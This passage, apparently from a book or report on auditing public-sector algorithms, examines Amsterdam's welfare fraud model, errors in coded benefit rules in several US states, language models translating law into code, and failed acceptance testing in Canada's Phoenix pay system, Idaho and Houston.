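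### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam could stop work on Smart Check, its model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation, whereas Ofqual had to produce grades by August whether or not its model worked well. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project using the city's documents and code. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

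The model was trained on past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". That label recorded an official's judgement, which the city admitted was partly subjective. The model scored each application on 15 facts about the applicant, which did not include gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

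The city had to choose what it meant by fairness. The first model gave the following results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Question | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | All flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
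| What share of those who need no investigation does it flag? | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| What share of its flags are wrong? | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model is harder on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and harder on Dutch applicants in the last. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of such people in each group, the third row would be equal, but the second would show 16 per cent of all Dutch applicants wrongly flagged and 12 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants. Both rows can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly.

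Amsterdam chose the second row, the share of each group that the model flags wrongly, because an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted to spread that harm evenly among the groups. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be flagged wrongly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

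The city corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the other cases it did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and outcomes for full-time parents were worse than before.

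From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. In November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

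A threshold that was too low is a plausible cause of the extra investigations. More than half the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, so a threshold suited to the training data would probably have led the model to flag too many people in daily use. Raising it would have been easy. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The city had also given the model all the screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals calculated by the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

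Still, the city had stated its aims in a way that could be tested, and it accepted the result. Stopping the project did not fully solve the fairness problem, since caseworkers using their own process had wrongly investigated women more often than men. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair, but one model and a three-month pilot are not enough to answer that question.

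Some critics objected to the city's plan to score every applicant in the first place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally for almost two years, was shocked when he heard about the plan, according to *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025). Choosing a different fairness measure would not have resolved his objection, because all such measures assume that applicants will be scored.

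### Does an objective function prove that lawmakers gave guidance?

Under US constitutional law, Congress may hand power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that machine learning can satisfy this rule. A model needs a mathematical objective, so an agency that uses a model must state its goal more precisely than a statute usually does. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron dispute that an objective function shows real guidance from lawmakers.

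The exam case falls under English law, but its public documents make it a useful test. It gives Coglianese and Lehr some support. Parliament gave Ofqual a duty to maintain standards, the minister asked for a spread of grades similar to previous years', and that goal is visible in the model's final step. A vague instruction to "be fair" would have been much harder to trace. Publishing the formula also let critics see exactly why a pupil had lost a grade.

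The guidance was in the statute and the minister's letter, and the formula shows only that Ofqual followed part of it. Neither document specified how many pupils Ofqual could mark down to prevent a given amount of inflation. Ofqual's staff decided that when they designed the formula, along with the thresholds of 5 and 15 that determined whose teachers' grades would count. The formula would have been just as precise if they had ignored the minister. Amsterdam's measure of wrongful flags was also exact, but the city chose it from several equally exact measures.

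Calo and Citron's argument about authority is therefore the stronger one. An objective function is good evidence of what an agency decided to pursue. To find out whether lawmakers wanted it, an auditor has to look for an instruction that covers the trade-off and predates the model.

### Signs of a bad proxy

Some signs are visible in the project file before anyone trains a model, and others appear only in its results.

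- The team chose the target because the data were already there. The file should name the quantity they would have preferred and explain why they couldn't collect it. At CarCorp, that was the dealers' decisions.
- The target records what officials did rather than what happened. Arrests are a common stand-in for crime, but they also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. As Passi and Barocas point out, test data with the same flaw will make the model look accurate.
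- The target fails to predict related outcomes. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking this. If unpaid bills really indicate cold homes, they should also predict complaints about damp or hospital visits in winter.
- The thing that matters can change without changing the result. In a large class, teachers could have raised every grade they submitted by one, and the model would have returned the same results as long as the ranking stayed the same.
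- Accuracy figures answer an easier question than the requirement does. Ofqual promised pupils the grade they would most likely have achieved, and then reported how often its model came within one grade.
- The training cases differ sharply from the cases the system will meet, as they did in Amsterdam.
- People on the project have begun to describe its purpose in terms of the proxy. An auditor can ask several of them separately what the system is for. If the data scientists answer "to find scores above 500" and the managers answer "to keep our customers", someone should check whether the first still serves the second.

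## Turning legal rules into code

When a system applies written rules, the law already states who qualifies, so nobody has to choose a target for the system to predict. Programmers still have to restate the law in code, which requires interpretation because every phrase must have an exact meaning. They often choose that meaning without asking anyone who knows the policy.

### From a statute to a decision table

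The translation usually takes four steps:

1. An analyst lists the facts on which the rule depends, such as age, income and who lives in the household.
2. Each fact becomes a field on a form, with a fixed set of permitted answers.
3. The analyst writes a decision table. Each row is a combination of answers and the result that follows from it.
4. Programmers load the table into a rules engine, which is software that asks for facts until it can match a row and then issues the result.

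The policy is in the table, so the same engine could run a different policy if the table were changed. If the analyst forgets a fact at the first step, that fact can never affect a decision. If the form has no answer that fits someone's life, that person must answer falsely or abandon the form.

Citron argues that translating rules into code is more likely to change their meaning than translating them into another human language, partly because computer languages have smaller vocabularies. The need to define every new term is probably a bigger problem than the small vocabulary, since programmers can add as many terms as they like. Reviews of the benefits systems in Texas and Colorado attributed some of the incorrect rules to programmers' lack of policy knowledge, and people who know both programming and policy are rare and expensive to hire.

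### A three-month limit with six exceptions

The three-month food stamp limit for unemployed adults without children shows what a missing exception does. Under the federal regulations in force when Citron wrote in 2008, it applied over any three-year period but exempted anyone who was:

- under 18, or 50 or older
- medically unfit for work
- the parent of a household member under 18
- living in a household with someone under 18
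- pregnant
- exempt from the programme's general work requirements.

The last exception refers to another list, which includes people who care for an incapacitated person and students enrolled at least half-time. But a separate rule bars most college students from food stamps unless they meet one of its own exceptions, such as working 20 hours a week.

A table with one yes-or-no column for the time limit and one for each of the six exceptions has 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations of answers. Programmers shorten it by checking the exceptions first and ignoring the other columns once an exception applies. The order of the checks then matters, because a program that reaches the exemption for students before the rule that bars them will pay people who don't qualify.

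The six applicants below are invented. None has a job, and each has already received food stamps for three months.

| Applicant | Program with the time limit only | Program with the six exceptions and the work rules | Program with the student rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman of 29, living alone | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Man of 52, living alone | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Man of 40, in a household with his sister and her ten-year-old | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
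| Pregnant woman of 24 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Woman of 35 who cares for her incapacitated father | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| College student of 22 who meets no student exception | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Only the last column follows the law. The simplest program wrongly refuses four of the six applicants, but a tester who tried only the first and last would find no errors. It correctly refuses the student, but for the wrong reason. The middle program is much better, but it pays the student in error because its author stopped one cross-reference too early.

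### Judgement and missing choices

Some legal terms can't be stored as a data field until someone has exercised judgement. Florida's benefits system handled one such term, "hardship", sensibly. The state limits how long a family can receive cash assistance but allows extensions for hardship. According to Citron, a caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to hardship, and entered yes or no into the computer.

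A fixed definition would have taken less work, but it can go out of date even when the words of the law stay the same. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examined four years of decisions on German hospitals, which must perform a minimum number of certain operations each year. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over that period, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were nevertheless entitled to operate rose from 34 to 64 per cent, a change that no threshold coded in the first year would have predicted.

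Menus cause less obvious problems when they leave out options. In New York, the food stamp system's drop-down list had no entry for "battered qualified aliens", a category of immigrants who have suffered domestic abuse and may be entitled to benefits. Caseworkers could not record what made these people eligible, and in 2006 a federal court ordered the city to fix the system. In Colorado, people who needed emergency help with their benefits had to call a number that offered nine choices, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid. This went on for two years, although federal law requires emergency help for people on food stamps. Whoever recorded the telephone menu probably did not know that it could conflict with that law.

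### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

The Colorado Benefits Management System went live in September 2004 to decide who could have Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. By April 2007, according to Citron, code writers had embedded "over nine hundred incorrect rules" in it. Her evidence includes the state's own notes on each correction. Three of the rules show how varied the mistakes were:

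- The system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.
- It refused to count telephone bills as a household expense, which could reduce a family's food stamps.
- It gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

The first rule added a condition to the law, and the other two left something out. Since the errors both denied and granted benefits, they probably didn't come from a hidden plan to save money.

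Before the launch, about 2.93 per cent of food stamp decisions were wrong. In 2005, 7.42 per cent were wrong, compared with 5.48 per cent nationally. The increase can't be attributed to the wrong rules alone, because the state had changed its whole system at once. The state auditor found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications. That figure is probably so much higher because many errors in a file don't change the final decision.

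A private contractor, EDS, built the rules engine and later ran the system, but programmers at the state's own human services and health departments wrote the decision tables and continued to maintain them. Outsourcing alone therefore does not explain the loss of the rules' intended meaning, since state programmers can misread a Medicaid regulation as easily as contractors can.

Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions before they became final. Citron attributes their failure to stop the errors to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence. That is probably part of the reason, but staff knew about many of the errors. They entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for getting around its faults. But the caseworkers had no authority over the tables. Newspapers wrote about the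 cancer rule in May 2005, and programmers corrected it in March 2007.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Bradley Ledgerwood, who lives in a small town in Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that Medicaid used to pay for 56 hours of his care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. After the state adopted an algorithm, he got 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. This 43 per cent cut matched the average among the people who sued.

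Researchers had designed the algorithm to sort people into groups according to the care they were likely to need. Their method filled 17 pages of code, and a software vendor built it into a product for Arkansas. At each handoff, the recipients trusted that the previous group had got it right.

According to *The Automated Administrative State*, the system reduced one amputee's care because he was recorded as having no "foot problems", which was literally true. The designers had presumably assumed that someone without foot problems needs less help, but that doesn't hold for people without feet. In the terms of the K, S, R test, the software met its specification, but the domain knowledge was wrong.

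Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, collected results like this in a memorandum on "Algorithm Absurdities". The litigation then exposed mistakes in the code. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and errors in how the code handled cerebral palsy reduced the hours of many people who, like Ledgerwood, had the condition. Brant Fries, who had led the algorithm's design, discovered an error in it while testifying. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, had missed the errors that De Liban's side found, and in many cases lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court stopped the state from using the algorithm.

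De Liban had less technical help than the state, but he had clients whose care had fallen while their health stayed the same. Each client gave him a specific result to trace back through the code. The officials knew the totals, which could look reasonable even when hundreds of individual results were wrong.

Some of the cuts were consistent with the state's goals. The state hoped to save money, and it was entitled to give some people fewer hours if it followed the required procedure. But no one with authority had decided to disregard diabetes.

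### Michigan and Tennessee

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. The program spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income, and compared the result with what the claimant had reported.

Michigan's program went further than Robodebt because it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case, and the penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment. Fraud requires intent, but the program judged it by comparing two wage figures, which contain no information about intent.

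Writers often quote an error rate of 93 per cent for the system, but they attach it to different totals. Ho and colleagues refer to nearly 40,000 people accused, and Brown and colleagues to roughly 48,000 accusations. The agency's own reviews produced three rates, each for a different set of cases:

| Review by the agency | Cases covered | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First review, published around the start of 2017 | 22,427 fraud findings made by the computer alone | 93% |
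| Wider review, later in 2017 | 40,195 findings made by the computer alone | 85% |
| Wider review, later in 2017 | 22,589 findings in which staff took some part | 44% |

Together, the wider review's figures imply that about 70 per cent of 62,784 findings were wrong. The error rate was lower in cases with some human involvement, although staff may have handled a different mix of cases. Nearly half of the people in that group were still wrongly accused, so adding an official was not enough to correct the formula's errors.

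Tennessee shows that recent, expensive systems can have these problems too. Deloitte and other contractors built TennCare Connect, which launched in 2019, for more than $400 million. In 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled that it had illegally denied benefits to thousands of people. He wrote that getting the coverage the law provides should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People’s Medicaid* explains that the system often failed to load the right data and assigned people to the wrong households. It also ended people's coverage without checking whether they qualified under another programme.

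### Writing law as code from the start

One proposed remedy is for lawyers and programmers to write the rules as code together, in a form both can read. As early as 1986, researchers translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

A more recent language, Catala, follows the structure of a statute. Its users write the general rule and then attach the exceptions, so a lawyer can check the code against the law clause by clause. The food stamp rule would begin with the three-month limit, with each exception listed separately below it. A missing exception would be much easier to see than in a table of 128 combinations.

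Catala has exposed at least one mistake in software for French family benefits, although accounts differ about which software. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says the mistake was in the program that the benefits agency uses to calculate payments. Bae's survey says that Catala's results matched those of the official simulator, and that the rule was missing from OpenFisca, a separate open-source model.

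People who encode the law still have to interpret it, even with a better programming language. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act and produced different programs unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Encoding the law together helps because such disagreements come up before the program is running.

Bae's own research concerns easily missed provisions that determine whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. That status brings tax and finance benefits. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but an addendum printed after the main text of the decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company that was too large under the new limits could therefore still qualify in March 2017, and a programmer who read only the main text would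 wrongly exclude it.

To measure this, Bae compared a coded version of the law with 10,901 yearly statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The code agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the statements without the transitional provision and 89 to 90 per cent with it. Companies can be mistaken about their own status, so not all of the remaining disagreement is due to errors in the code. The statements are still a more independent check than answers written by the programmer, because the companies wrote them without seeing Bae's interpretation.

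### Language models as translators

Agencies can now ask a language model to translate legal rules into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) describes how Georgetown University researchers tried this on US benefits rules using GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

In one experiment, the model filled in a template of food stamp rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. The researchers had to write the template by hand, because without one the results changed with the wording of the request. Working from memory, the model got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it did well on rules that are the same across the country, such as work requirements. When a search tool supplied passages from the official manuals, all but one category in each state was fully correct. Georgia's error arose because the researchers' collection lacked the relevant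 passage and the model answered anyway.

Another experiment asked for a working program to decide whether a food stamp applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers tried three methods:

- A short request with the policy text produced a program that could crash, because one rule needed the applicant's school status and the program never asked for it.
- A request with detailed instructions produced the best program, but it was only partly correct.
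- A sequence of three requests, from policy to summary, from summary to pseudocode (a plain-language outline of the program) and from pseudocode to code, produced a program that did not run.

The researchers had expected the sequence to reduce errors. Instead, each step introduced one, much as might happen in a chain of government offices. The policy required people aged 51 to 59 to register, with exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The summary left out the exemptions. The pseudocode then exempted every carer, without checking whom they cared for. The final program depended on whether the applicant was the head of a household, but the pseudocode didn't list that as a fact to collect, so the program crashed, which was the least dangerous of these errors because somebody was bound to notice it.

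This was a small test of one rule in one state. The researchers judged the programs by hand, without a set of cases prepared by policy experts. The results show how a model can lose an exemption, but not how often today's models do.

Newer results are much better, though they come from different tasks. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to translate tax rules and cases into logic without worked examples. Smaller models solved at most a handful of the cases, while every larger one solved at least 10 per cent. *Law And Order* (2026) had seven models write tax programs and repair them whenever they failed a set of test cases. On a separate set of returns, the best model's program got every return completely right, while the other models' programs got between zero and 95 per cent completely right.

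The programs score higher when individual boxes are counted instead of whole returns. The one that got no return completely right still filled in 55.7 per cent of the boxes correctly, and another got 97.6 per cent of the boxes right but only 85 per cent of the returns. A taxpayer or benefit claimant needs the whole result to be right. Some studies report whether code is syntactically valid, meaning that it obeys the grammar of the language. This is an even weaker measure, because valid code can still apply the wrong law. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which 88.8 per cent of the Catala code written by GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid.

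Checking the meaning is harder than it looks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a model solution from a set of legal test problems. The program calculates the tax on an income of $42,876, but its author left out the lower limit of each tax bracket. Three brackets therefore apply at once:

- 5,535 + 28% × (42,876 − 36,900) = $7,208
- 20,165 + 31% × (42,876 − 89,150) = $5,820
- 35,928.50 + 36% × (42,876 − 140,000) = $964

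Only the first is correct. The program passed because its check tested whether it could produce $7,208 but not whether it also produced other answers.

A test written by the person who interpreted the law measures agreement with that person's interpretation, which is not necessarily correct. Bae's experiment with four language models illustrates this problem. The models wrote rules for the Korean question after receiving different selections of the law. Supplying the right provisions seemed to help more when Bae compared the results with his own version of the rules than when he compared them with the companies' statements. He warns that this analysis was exploratory and that the difference is partly built into the method.

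### Should the model write the rules or apply them?

An agency could also skip the code and ask a model to decide each case directly from the legal text. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law. In the other seven, it wrongly rejected an eligible case. When the researchers ran each of those seven ten times, it was wrong all 70 times. A prompt designed to fix the problem reduced the wrongful rejections to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

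By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The improvement is awkward for an agency that has to treat people alike, because two applicants with identical facts could get different answers a month apart even though nobody in government had changed the rule.

Simpson and colleagues therefore recommend that a model write the rules once, that experts review them, and that conventional software apply them. They work for a company that sells such a system. The system's perfect score on their 225 scenarios measures agreement with the company's own rules. It also beat three leading models on 949 cases from an outside collection of legal tasks, which is more convincing evidence. The researchers' basic argument is sound regardless of the product's merits, because an auditor can read a fixed set of rules and rerun an old decision.

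Better models will probably eliminate most of the missing variables and dropped exemptions, but they can't settle what the law means where it is unclear. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares model-written versions of EU provisions by looking for cases where their outcomes differ. An agency could use this method by having several models translate a rule and sending every case where the results differ to the policy team. If it relies on a single translation, it may never learn that the law can be read another way.

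### What an auditor can check in the rules

An auditor who can obtain the decision tables should start there, but may have to insist. According to the Georgetown researchers, no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source when they wrote in 2025. Several signs of trouble are visible without much technical skill:

- A row of the table cites no section of the law. Colorado's limits for cancer patients could not have cited one.
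- The law contains more exceptions than the table does. Counting every "unless", "except" and cross-reference takes an afternoon and would have exposed the simplest food stamp program.
- A category in the law has no matching entry on the form, or a rule uses a fact that the form never collects.
- Rules have no start and end dates, so that nobody can tell which version applied to an old case, or whether a transitional provision was still in force.
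- Staff enter false information to get correct results. Each such workaround identifies a rule that somebody already knows to be wrong.
- Refusals or accusations jump when the system is launched, although neither the law nor the population has changed. Brown and colleagues note that MiDAS made five times as many fraud accusations as the system before it.
- Nobody at the agency can take one refused applicant and explain, from the statute to the letter, why the answer was no.

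## Testing, acceptance and changes after launch

A buyer who can't see inside a system can still test it before paying. The contract usually sets acceptance criteria. The buyer's staff run test cases, compare the results with the correct ones and sort the failures by severity. When few enough failures remain, an official signs a certificate declaring the system fit for use. This is called acceptance, and the buyer then owes the vendor payment. Later changes often cost extra, so mistakes that remain after acceptance tend to go unfixed.

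### Why a perfect test result can mislead

Testers need to know the correct answer for each test case, and they normally take it from the specification. Suppose the heating agency's testers write 150 cases, including incomes of £1,499 and £1,500, children a day short of their fifth birthday, and families with twins. The program gets all 150 right, and the agency accepts it.

The boy who lives with his grandmother is probably not among the test cases, because nobody reading the specification would have a reason to think of him. Adding him wouldn't help, because the tester would look up the rule, find that the program should read the income at the registered address, and write down "no grant" as the correct answer. When the program refused the grant, the tester would record a pass.

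So the system passes verification and fails validation. To find this out, the agency needs correct answers from a source other than the specification. It could take 100 families from nursery lists, ask where each child lives and what the household earns, and use the mandate to work out who should get the money. If the program misses seven families who qualify, the specification is wrong, even if the program follows it exactly.

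When a new system replaces an old one, the agency can also run both for a while and compare their results. This works well if the old system was mostly right, but it will miss any error the two share. A pilot goes further by putting the system in front of a few real users, so the agency can see what happens when data arrive late or users misread the screens.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government planned a pilot for Phoenix, its new payroll system, but launched the system without one. Phoenix is ordinary software rather than AI, but few cases show as clearly how officials removed requirements before a launch. This account comes from the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), for which auditors read the emails of ten senior executives.

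The project was meant to make it cheaper and more efficient to pay 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Treasury Board, which acts as the government's employer, had approved $155 million for the software. In spring 2012 IBM, the vendor, put the cost at $274 million. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, did not consider asking for more money. The three executives who ran the project worked with IBM to shrink the system to fit the budget.

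The Phoenix executives removed or deferred more than 100 important functions. One was retroactive pay, which an employee needs if, for example, she stands in for her manager in March and the paperwork arrives in May. Another was the automatic calculation of pay increases for such temporary roles. They also cut staff, left some functions untested and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. They planned to restore the missing functions once every department had moved to Phoenix.

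Large projects have to balance cost, time and scope, so cutting functions was not wrong in itself. But the executives never recalculated the expected savings, and the department did not give the other departments a full list of functions to review or approve. Pay specialists in those departments could have identified the functions their departments needed most.

The department had identified 984 functions that pay staff needed at launch. Auditors checked 111 and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, so about two in five of the functions checked were missing or had failed. Nobody had retested the failed functions or tested the system as a whole.

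The pilot would have tried Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay people. Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, which were the best reason to hold the pilot. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because of these problems and because rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

| Who | What they knew before the launch | Their part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The three Phoenix executives | Critical functions were missing, major defects remained, and some tests had failed or were unfinished | Responsible for deciding whether to launch |
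| Treasury Board | The department had not informed it of the removed functions | Could have been asked for more money |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | Its consultants warned on 11 February 2016 that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time | Sent the warning to the department |
| Fourteen departments and agencies | Testing was incomplete and unsuccessful, and training was inadequate | Raised concerns but had no vote |
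| More than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers | Over 100 defects remained, but they heard that staff had "manual solutions" | Met only as an advisory forum |
| The deputy minister in charge | The executives told him on 18 February that everything was ready | Relied on the executives alone |

An outside review had also declared Phoenix ready. The executives had approved the review's questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The department launched Phoenix in two stages, on 24 February and 21 April 2016, and nobody documented the decision to proceed.

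In April 2017, about 51 per cent of employees had an error in one of their paycheques, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. By the end of June, over- and underpayments totalled more than $520 million. Removing functions such as retroactive pay contributed to these errors, but so did an earlier decision to move pay staff to a single centre, where backlogs were growing before Phoenix launched.

The department argued at the time that a delay was also risky, because it lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running. The constraint was real, but the shortage of advisers came partly from the project's own plan to save money by cutting their jobs. The executives had formal authority over the launch. However, the Treasury Board had approved a project with certain functions and savings, and nobody asked whether it still wanted the project without them. The aim of paying people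 correctly degraded when the executives made that choice for the Board.

### Idaho's home-care budgets

Phoenix's faults were obvious within weeks because employees know what their salary should be, whereas people receiving care have no such figure to compare with.

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Every year an assessor records each person's needs, and software converts that record into a budget. For one woman in 2011, the software started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then adjusted for her other needs. The total limited what she could spend on care that year.

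The state's health department built this tool from its own records for 2009 and 2010. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how few of them were usable:

- The department started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous.
- In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in its systems.
- More than 18 per cent of the records that then remained had incomplete or unbelievable information, such as a budget of $24 million for one person.
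- Staff eventually loaded 998 records, and the statistical software could use 733 of them, about a fifth of the original number.

(*The Automated Administrative State* applies the 18 per cent to the records used to build the tool, but the court was describing an earlier stage of the sorting.)

The department replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the missing people differ from the rest. One region was substantially underrepresented, which the department's own analyst attributed to a change in record-keeping there. The court also reasoned that the number of known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

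The department knew that the tool would give some people too little. Its programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need a larger budget, and its analyst put the figure at up to 10 per cent, or 360 people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. But if nine people each leave $2,000 unspent and a tenth person is $10,000 short, the group is $8,000 under budget and the tenth person still can't pay for all the care they need.

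Staff also knew they needed to recalculate the tool every year but never did, and they did not check how many people had too little. The lawsuit that exposed the tool's faults may also have helped to preserve them. The programme manager testified that the department had intended to run regular tests but stopped on legal advice once the case began.

The court ruled in 2016 that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their right to due process, and ordered the department to plan improvements and regular testing. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, a page by the civil liberties group that represents the participants, the state agreed to finish a fair system by 2020, received a final deadline of 2022 and still had not finished in 2024. That year the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps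 the parties carry out a settlement.

### Houston's teacher scores

Acceptance covers a particular use, and a buyer can change the use without modifying the software. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, Houston's school district first used teacher performance scores to award bonuses and later used them to decide which teachers should lose their jobs.

The vendor, SAS, compared the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the state average. In simplified form, it then calculated:

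Index = (students' average growth − state average growth) ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how much the result could vary by chance. Teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective, which the school board's monitoring defined as a score of −2 or lower. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that the share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3 to 25 per cent over three school years.

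The change of use made the same statistical error far more harmful. If errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score −2 or lower by bad luck. Under a bonus scheme, those 23 would lose some money at most. If the district had met its goal of removing 85 per cent of them, about 20 would have lost their jobs.

The judge, Stephen Smith, separated two questions that correspond to verification and validation. One was whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method. The district could not tell, because SAS kept the method secret and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with much more access than a teacher would have. To correct a mistake, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everybody else's score.

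The other question was whether the score measured good teaching, and the legal standard for that is low. An expert for the teachers had agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith rejected this part of their case, holding that governments may use "blunt tools". He allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that they had no fair way to challenge a score. The parties then settled, so there was no final finding on that claim. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the terms include an end to the use of the scores and $237,000 for the union's legal fees.

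The school board was entitled to adopt a new dismissal policy, so the change of purpose was not itself degradation. But the board's approval did not make an unaudited score reliable enough to use in dismissals. The district needed to make a new acceptance decision, based on evidence about how the score would affect individual teachers.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers systems that the auditors picked themselves, whereas lawsuits tend to bring the worst systems to light. The government had no framework of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors drew one up in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. They then assessed algorithms in current use, each from a different organisation. They looked for systems with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of misuse,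 and included both simple and complex ones.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three algorithms met all the basic requirements: one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. The police, whose algorithm was one of the other six, did not check its crime forecasts for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

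The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its software assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly. If the software rejected more photographs of people with darker skin, for example, the office might learn of it only from complaints.

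The auditors deliberately looked for risky systems, so two-thirds is not an estimate of the failure rate across the Dutch government. Because many of the requirements concern management and security, a system could probably meet them all and still serve the wrong goal.

A later investigation by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), suggests that the problem persists. In it, 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems and said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. The government did not know whether many of the systems worked as intended. The Court now examines three algorithms in each yearly audit, according to a letter to parliament from a junior interior minister (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In 2025 the Court audited a risk scan that the benefits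 agency UWV uses to look for people who may be to blame for their own unemployment. Three systems a year are too few to show whether the pass rate has risen since 2022.

### Human review as the last safeguard

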